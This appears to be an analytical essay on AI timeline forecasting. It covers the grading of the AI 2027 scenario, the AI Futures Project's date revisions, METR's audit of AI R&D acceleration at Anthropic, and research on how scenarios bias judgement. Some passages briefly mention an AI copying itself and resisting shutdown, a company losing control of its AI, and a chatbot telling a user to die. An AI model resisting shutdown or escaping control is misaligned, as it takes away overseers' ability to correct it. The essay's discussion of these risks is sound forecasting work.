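These exercises did little to change minds. The adversarial collaboration took participants about 1,200 hours in total, if the medians were typical, and moved the sceptics' median forecast by 0.02 points. This may be partly because the participants had no new evidence to share. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had run studies with their opponents. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and about 41% that it was complicated, often because the work had shown when each theory held. These are self-reports, and people may like to think of themselves as open-minded. Such scholars can also test their disagreements by experiment, whereas nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

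In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to give one, while sceptics can point to the past. Another reader agreed that this was probably why, but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. This reader argued that if such an argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to be an exception, and added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because their work matters enormously if they are right.

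That criticism has some force, but the second reader gave the sceptics' record too much weight. Superforecasters earned that record mostly on questions about the next year or two. The institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that they did no better overall than the experts on the tournament questions that have since been settled. A participant's refusal to change their mind is therefore weak evidence about 2100, whether they are sceptical or concerned.

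The map is more useful to people outside the dispute. Before the project, a foundation that wanted to inform both camps might reasonably have paid for better studies of AI's effect on economic growth. The participants' answers suggest that tests of whether AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down would be a better use of the money, since these were the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. A short memo could have proposed the same tests, but it could not have shown that growth figures, which many people in the field consider important, would leave both camps' views unchanged.

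The map also has a built-in weakness because its measurements rely on people's predictions of how they would react. A sceptic asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown may picture a harmless case that only just meets the definition, while a concerned participant pictures an AI defying a government. When a real case arrives, both will see the same event, and either may react differently from what they wrote in 2023 or argue that it doesn't count as resisting shutdown.

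Most of the institute's questions resolve in 2030, when it will be clear which camp forecast the intervening years better. The institute also hopes to learn whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold distinctive views about the long run. It has not decided how much anyone should trust the winning camp's estimate for 2100, and it would be better to agree on that before the winner is known.

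## Do forecasters revise their views well as events unfold?

Forecasters have to decide how much each new AI result should change their estimates. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the answer if they can say how likely the result was under each view of the future.

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a fast future, in which AI takes over most AI research by 2030, and a 60% chance to a slow one. AI then saturates a well-known group of benchmarks, meaning that its scores get so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer separate good models from better ones. The forecaster had thought this 90% likely in a fast future and 80% likely in a slow one. The chance of a fast future becomes:

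(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 = 43%

Suppose instead that an outside audit finds that AI has doubled the speed of AI research, which the forecaster had thought 50% likely in a fast future and 5% likely in a slow one. Starting again from 40%, the chance becomes:

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.23 = 87%

The audit moves the estimate much further because it was ten times as likely in a fast future as in a slow one, while saturation was only 1.125 times as likely. Matching one such audit would take about twenty independent saturated benchmarks, and benchmarks aren't independent, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others.

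The chance of a fast future would have fallen to 25% without benchmark saturation, and to a similar 26% without the audit's finding. Poor benchmark results would therefore count against a fast future much more than good results count for it.

Most near-term evidence about AI resembles saturation, which *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both predicted. But Bayes' rule doesn't supply the likelihoods. Two people who apply it perfectly will still disagree if only one thinks a slow future would produce the same audit result half the time.

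### Measuring the world against a scenario

The AI Futures Project uses a method that doesn't need likelihoods. The team writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and estimates how fast they are moving compared with the story. It then stretches or compresses the rest of the story by the same factor. Since the story began in April 2025:

new date = April 2025 + (date in the scenario − April 2025) / pace

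The team treats the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025, as the scenario's date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point takes 28 months, which gives August 2027. At 60%, it takes 35 months, which gives March 2028.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated from the scenario's quantitative predictions that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's year of runaway progress, from automated coding to superintelligence, would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected the supply of computing power and researchers to grow more slowly than before, so it moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

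| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Length of coding task AI can do at 80% success | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
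| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Rising through 2025 | Well behind |

The overall figure depends on how the team averages its 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Averaging within each category first gives between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because the results on computing power were good. The team preferred the lower figures because it is more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much companies will have. That choice is reasonable, and it made the team's own scenario look worse. It also matters a lot, because a pace of 58% puts the automated coder in April 2028 and a pace of 84% puts it in May 2027.

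The two figures for coding tasks also differ only because the team used two baselines. Measured progress was slightly faster than in a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

Qualitative predictions were harder to grade than numerical ones. The scenario had AI agents taking instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams, and the team judged that passage fairly accurate even though it didn't think people had used agents there very much. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. The team called the "MechaHitler" episode of 2025 a potential counterexample, but a footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users provoked, and users had provoked some of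 the behaviour in that episode. The team clearly marked itself down for the prediction that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, since the real lead among American companies was at most about two months. A reader complained that the team hadn't said which company was in front.

### A forecast can fall behind before it starts

The worst result was for "uplift", the multiplier on the speed of AI research. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the shortfall arose mainly because the team had sharply lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the beginning.

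A made-up example shows why this is awkward to grade. Suppose forecasters believe that uplift is 1.2 and predict that it will be 1.5 a year later. At the end of the year, they learn that it was really 1.05 at the start and has since risen to 1.2. Measured against their original figures, uplift has not risen at all, so progress gets a grade of zero. But the extra speed, meaning the part of uplift above 1, has grown fourfold, when they expected it to grow two and a half times. The grade is therefore badly misleading about the trend, even though it is correct about the level.

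The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the headline figure of 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. By the team's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of the leading companies, a measure of real usefulness, had since risen above the prediction. The objection to the average was sound, because if the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, building many data centres can't make up for low uplift. But uplift was also the quantity the team could measure least well, so the low estimate was weak evidence that the shortfall would last.

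In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the team had also changed the list of predictions. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing power predictions for late 2025. Removing them is reasonable because predictions whose deadlines passed a year ago are little help in measuring the current pace, but it is risky to let the people who wrote the predictions decide which ones have expired. The team published a spreadsheet of its estimates, so anyone can put the old predictions back, but it would have been easier for readers if the team had also reported the August result using the February list.

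The team also reported failures in its August grading. The scenario's section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but the section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", had not. China had apparently neither merged its AI projects nor made acquiring chips a national priority. In the scenario, the leading company was also secure by then against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but the team doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was. The scenario's largest error was on how much the public would care about AI. The team wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier but the survey showed no change. The survey may have been the wrong one, but forecasters are more likely to question a survey that goes against them.

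### Where the authors' dates went

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Their later forecasts refer to several different milestones, which news reports often mixed up. One is strong AGI, or the team's nearly equivalent "top-expert-dominating AI". Another, the automated coder, is much easier to build. Between them is the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

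| When stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The second column shows that Kokotajlo's forecast in the second row is for an easier task than his forecast in the first, so the change in date doesn't mean he became slightly more aggressive. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports a comment he wrote around that time, saying that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". The article also gives 2034 as the team's new date for superintelligence and quotes Malcolm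 Murray, an expert in AI risk management, as saying that many people had pushed their dates later during the year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. The team had also seen a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

Then the dates moved about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons. METR had revised its test suite and measured newer models, and progress on the suite had continued at the faster rate seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The team also gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers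 at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody could check this change against data. A plain exponential curve that starts at 1.5 hours gives a rough estimate of how much each change mattered. Three working years is about 12 doublings away. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 18 months, and lowering the threshold to one year brings it forward by another 6. So in this simplified version, about three-quarters of the shift came from his new estimate of the trend, and the rest from his impression of Claude Opus 4.6.

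In August the team stopped relying on the time horizon alone. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one from the leading company's revenue and one from coding uplift. For the second, Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, assumed that the extra speed (the part above 1) doubles every five months, and thought that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

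The starting value could have been almost anything between 1.04 and 4. METR had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. Raising the starting value from 1.2 to 4 moves the automated coder from May 2029 to September 2027. The doubling time is no more certain. Two Anthropic surveys seven months apart gave uplifts of 1.25 and then 4, but these are hard to compare, because the first was a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean. One reader also asked why any speed-up should show that a company can do without programmers, since a tool that makes them 20 times as fast may still be useless without them.

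Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for each method. They admitted that they might have been unconsciously drawn to values that confirmed their existing views, although they had mostly tried not to look at the results first. The agreement would have been much stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs without knowing one another's answers.

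The median dates for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later and then earlier again. Both changes could be reasonable responses to the same news if Metaculus users had expected more AI progress that year than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. A median can also move later without any news. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, if it has not already arrived, always has a median about 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI, that median moves one year later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about how fast AI is improving. A small shift to a later date is therefore weak evidence that people have become more sceptical.

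### The report from inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which is very close to the audit in the opening example. METR's staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, seeing internal data and interviewing researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

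Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made the largest revision in the project's history. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had (1 plus 80% of 0.9). *AI 2027* reaches that rate five months later, so the quantity that had been furthest behind the scenario in February was now ahead of it.

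Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the team's own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. The team had published those settings less than three months earlier. Lifland and colleagues then discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, which is a way of applying Bayes' rule by simulation. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. The median was later when they also required the model to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May.

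The results of this kind of filter are only as reliable as the model behind it. If fewer than one run in 25 passes, those that do probably have unusual settings, and some may match the new figure for the wrong reasons. The team therefore compared the result with those of cruder methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains employees reported gave mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but nearly all of them rest on data from one company.

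The audit in the opening example was ten times as likely in a fast future as in a slow one. METR's report is weaker evidence, because several things could have produced the same result in a slow future. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index it used covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation for the gap is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from another mistaken starting point. If the report was only three times as likely in a fast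 future, someone who began at 40% should still make a large change, to 67%.

Outsiders can't settle which ratio is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* allows that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. Readers who can't examine those models have to take METR's word for the most important difference.

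Zvi thought the revision was late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he asks what people had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document published six weeks earlier. His complaint is fair in principle, because someone who can predict that a report will shorten their timelines should shorten them before it appears. But companies have reasons to exaggerate, so an outside group's agreement with them is new information. Zvi also thought some people were now overreacting, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

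Many other forecasters became more alarmed in the same two weeks. Their alarm adds little evidence, because they were mostly reacting to the same report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out how small this circle is. Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who warned of a possible disaster within six months.

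Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reached a different conclusion using data on how AI performed on real work inside OpenAI and Google. It found that the length of research task OpenAI's systems could do at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures. Both findings could be correct. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while OpenAI's struggle with poorly specified work. In that case, a great deal depends on what share of AI research is poorly specified, which neither dataset measures.

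### How indicators fail

A forecaster who revises in response to a measurement relies on it to mean the same thing from one year to the next. SWE-bench Verified shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI found faulty tests in about 82 of its 500 problems. If no correct solution could pass those tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, which is below the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2025. Some of what the *AI 2027* team graded as slow progress may therefore have been a fault in the test. The error could also go the other way, since a model that had seen the problems in training might pass a faulty test that a good programmer would fail.

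Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems in the 2025 survey. The corrected benchmark is better for measuring the next model, but its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the old version. Anyone estimating a trend across the two versions has to retest the older models.

METR's time horizons had a different problem. To show that an AI can do tasks that take a person a month, someone has to write such tasks and time people on them. By 2026 the best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks, so the indicator that the AI Futures Project had considered its best single piece of evidence became unreliable just when it mattered most. The team had foreseen this in February. It had also begun to doubt that even a perfectly measured horizon could show when an automated coder would arrive, because nobody knew what horizon one would need, or whether any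 finite horizon would be enough.

The replacements are easier to interpret but harder to measure. Revenue is mostly public and reflects what customers will pay for, but it also rises when a company spends more of its computing power on serving customers. Uplift is closest to what the forecasters care about, but the best evidence for it is people's opinions. In October, Anthropic's employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If half of a project consists of waiting for experiments to run, staff who do the other half 12 times as fast finish the project only about 1.8 times as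 fast.

### Learning, or protecting a thesis?

In November 2025, as the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario were moving their dates later, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, treated the change as a refutation. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that the United States had built its AI policy on a fantasy. A year later the forecasters were predicting 2027 again. Marcus may still be right about AGI, but he shouldn't have relied on their revision, because a change in a forecaster's median is only a change in an opinion about the evidence.

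He was right to suspect a theory whose date can always move. If a missed prediction only delays the intelligence explosion and a correct one confirms it, no result can count against the theory. One sign of this would be a date that keeps moving in the same direction, because a forecaster who could foresee the next revision should already have made it. The authors' dates moved later in 2025, earlier in April 2026, slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November, so they don't seem to be getting steadily later.

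In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts and he himself had also underestimated it. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Forecasters who are surprised in the same direction year after year are probably revising their views too little each time.

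Changing direction isn't enough to show that forecasters are learning, however, since someone who overreacts to every headline would do the same. Stronger evidence is that they said beforehand how likely the new evidence was. Lifland and colleagues met this standard in November, when they reported that their model had given the new figure a probability of less than 4% and listed possible reasons for its failure. Reporting this was less risky because the surprise favoured their original story. The 2025 revisions are better evidence of good faith, because they went against the story and critics used them immediately.

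The team's judgements about its own mistakes have been less stable. In August, Lifland looked back at his April 2025 forecast. His model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he had chosen 2030 to allow for errors he hadn't thought of. He now believed that 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date, so he again planned to forecast a later date than the model's, though by a smaller margin. Three months later, he expected an AI more advanced than the superhuman coder in 2027. He had allowed only for unknown errors that would make the model's forecast too early, but some make a forecast too late.

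Forecasters can also protect a thesis by changing what they are forecasting. Until August, the team's members had been making different assumptions about whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. The team then decided that every forecast would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This made the dates clearer, but it also gave the team a possible excuse. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, somebody will have to decide whether companies slowed enough for the forecast not to count. The team could make that decision much more credible by stating its criteria now.

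Redwood Research asked Anthropic for something similar. It thought the company's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was only about 6% likely to come true. It gave Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but wanted more precise terms and intermediate predictions. The AI Futures Project has supplied some intermediate predictions. In February it listed what the scenario's pace implied for the end of 2026, including $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and an AI that can do coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80% success. Anthropic had passed the revenue figure by the end of July. The coding figure looks much less likely. Three working weeks is 120 hours, and METR's May result of 3 hours and 6 minutes would have to double more than five times to reach it, which would take about 21 months at four months per doubling. By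 that measure, events are far behind the scenario, even though they have supposedly overtaken it. METR also may not have long enough tasks to test whether an AI has reached the three-week mark.

The team also wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. That is honest, but it delays any test of the theory. A forecast can even become less certain as evidence comes in. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the range of dates, one author replied for the AI Futures Project that it should on average, but that the range might widen if progress looked slower, because the probability would spread over more distant years. A wider range after slower progress can therefore be correct, but a forecaster who wanted to avoid being wrong again would also publish one.

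Bayes' rule can separate the two. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of the theory that AI will soon speed up its own development, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 70% if the theory is right and 5% if it is wrong. If none has arrived by then and nobody has slowed development, their confidence in the theory should fall to 56%. If none has arrived a year later, and they had put the chances for that date at 90% and 10% respectively, it should fall to 31%. The forecaster may well then move the date to 2030. But if they are still 80% sure of the theory, they have kept it by ignoring the evidence, and readers can only tell if the chances were written down before 2027 began.

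## What do detailed scenarios do to their readers' judgement?

Readers can hold a forecaster to probabilities written down in advance, but *AI 2027* reached most of its audience as a story, through a website and a video. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how stories about the future affect people's estimates of what will happen.

### Why write a story at all?

Writing a story means filling in steps that a general claim can leave out. Someone can warn that a company might lose control of its AI without deciding who would notice, who would have the authority to switch the AI off, or why that person might hesitate. The AI Futures Project had to decide such things for its story, in which an employee leaks the evidence and a committee votes on whether to slow down. A reader who doubts that a company would let government people onto that committee has found a specific disagreement that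 might never have come up in a general discussion about losing control.

Stories also reach people who would not read a timelines model. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the scenario.

Detail makes a forecast more informative, too. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) proposes that uncertain speakers should weigh how useful a statement would be if true against how likely it is to be true. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" can be a better forecast than "between 3% and 12%", although the wider range is more likely to be right. Suppose the narrow range has a 60% chance of being right and would be worth 10 points to a planner if it were, while the wide range has a 90% chance and would be worth 5. The narrow range then has the higher expected value, at 6 points compared with 4.5.

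A story as long as *AI 2027* has almost no chance of being right throughout, so by this measure it is worth almost nothing as a single claim. Its value must come from parts that readers can judge separately. But Tversky and Kahneman also found that people often judge a story as a whole, and that adding detail can make it more convincing.

### When a longer story seems likelier

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both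 do. Yet the second group's estimates were, on average, more than three times as high as the first group's.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
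| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

(The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

The link between cause and effect seems to mislead people. In another test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with another man's age, the share making this mistake fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. That figure is often high, and it raises their estimate of the chance that both occur.

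The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that misreading can't explain the Istanbul result. Someone who saw both statements might take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", but each forecaster saw only one.

A better defence of the forecasters is that those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic crisis that the others had not considered. If so, their higher estimate was reasonable, and the group that judged the suspension alone had guessed too low. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody mentioned Poland to that group and asked again, and it can't show which group was closer to the truth. This defence is also a good argument for writing scenarios, since a story can show readers a route they had missed.

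Tversky and Kahneman accepted part of that argument. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help to set limits on its probability. But they warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate a probability, partly because scenarios bias people towards expecting plans to succeed. Each step of a long plan can be likely even when the whole plan will probably fail, so a story of its success sounds convincing. The plan could fail at any step, but a story about any one of those failures sounds far-fetched. *AI 2027* has the same advantage over its alternatives. A chip shortage, a war, a new law or a technical dead end could each interrupt the events it describes, but a list of such interruptions is much less gripping than the story.

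Asking about a story in a different way can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and then what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. The second figure was higher for 65% of students, although everyone in the second group also belongs to the first. Only 25% made this error when asked for numbers out of 100 men, and 11% when they also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating the overlap.

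A scenario's publisher could use the same method. It could ask readers on its website to picture 100 futures and say in how many AI takes over AI research before 2028, then in how many of those China has already stolen a leading model. A reader who had learned of a new way that AI could progress quickly would raise the first number, while one who had only been carried along by the story might give a second number that was too large relative to the first.

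### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in how many games they predicted the team would win.

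Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference to their estimates. This suggests that a scenario with long explanatory notes can change a reader's estimate because the reader pictures the event, even if the reasons in the notes have no effect.

Imagining an event can also affect what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes 1982 experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime became more convinced that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

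Sherman and his colleagues attribute such effects to how easily an event comes to mind, and they argue that an event can seem less likely if people try to imagine it and find it hard. So a scenario could make some events seem more likely and others less likely. Most people can picture a stolen file or a bioweapon, but they may struggle to picture an AI whose goals resemble nothing a human wants. They might come away more worried about theft and less worried about the AI's goals, without having learned anything about how likely either danger is. Nobody has tested this with *AI 2027*.

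### Do scenarios make people less sure?

Scenario planners hope that describing several futures will stop managers from trusting any one forecast too much. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues looked for experiments on this and found two, with opposite results (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014).

In *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students forecast quantities connected with a business problem they had chosen, such as a profit margin or a market share. Their ranges became wider after they used scenarios, which meant they were less sure of the exact figure. Schoemaker thought scenarios worked by setting one bias against another. For example, a manager might be too confident that next year's profit margin will be between 10% and 12%. A vivid story about a price war makes a margin of 4% seem more likely than it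 is, so the manager widens the range.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 people read two scenarios, one or none, and then forecast a quantity, such as the murder rate in Chicago, over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

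Phadnis and his colleagues suggested two reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, had no comparison group of people who had seen no scenario, and his students knew more about their subject. The two experiments may also disagree less than they seem to, because they did not measure the same thing. Someone who expects AGI between 2030 and 2040, and then widens the range to 2027 to 2060, is less sure of the date but may feel more confident that the range contains it, and should, because the range is wider. Kuhn and Sniezek recorded both confidence and uncertainty, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty.

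Phadnis and his colleagues then ran their own tests at three American transport agencies, where invited experts judged real investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. The experts filled in a questionnaire before seeing any scenario. Each then read one scenario, watched a video about it and spent a morning discussing it in a group. In the afternoon, the groups compared their results across all the scenarios. The experts answered the same questionnaire after each stage.

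In a scenario exercise at an ocean port, experts' average confidence was 0.811 at the start and 0.814 at the end. Yet 69% of the individual judgements had changed, so rises and falls in confidence had cancelled out. Working through a single scenario shifted experts' judgements to fit it. Of the judgements that changed after the morning session, 47% became more favourable to the investment, but the share was 63% for investments that the group thought useful in its scenario and 31% for those it thought wasteful. Experts who had been certain at the start changed 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for the whole group, partly because someone who is already certain cannot become more so.

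The third workshop suggests a benefit from using several scenarios. Its 27 experts chose among investment options that ranged from funding specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. Over the day, the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. However, none of the workshops had a comparison group, and experts who discussed the same investments for a day without scenarios might also have shifted toward more flexible options.

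Scenarios can also make forecasts less accurate. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of past weekly demand for six products and asked them to forecast demand for the next week. Two-thirds of the students also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. The researchers had made the graphs by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios were off by 16.9 units on average, while those with mildly worded scenarios were off by 24.3 and those with strongly worded ones by 23.4.

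Goodwin and his colleagues think students paid attention to whichever scenario fitted the latest demand figure, so when demand had just been high, they focused on the best case and discounted the worst. The scenarios also did not reduce students' overconfidence. The researchers used each student's stated confidence to estimate the standard deviation of the random variation the student expected. With or without scenarios, these estimates averaged about 5 or 6 units, but the true figure was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the others.

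A pair of opposite stories can push people towards extremes as well. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a given scenario would come true. Those who also saw an opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts for the first one, and were more confident in them, even though the second scenario described another possible world and should have made no difference. *AI 2027* has two opposite endings, so readers may think the race ending more disastrous, and the slowdown ending safer, than if they had read only one.

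### How far this carries over to AI

Most of these experiments used students, short texts and familiar subjects, whereas someone who chooses to read *AI 2027* may spend hours on it, look up the appendices and then read a critic's reply. The demand experiment was also an unusually unfavourable test of scenarios, because the numbers were random and no story could have helped anyone predict them. A scenario about AI can contain useful information, such as the fact that stolen model weights become more valuable as AI speeds up research, and a reader who didn't know this should change their view after learning it.

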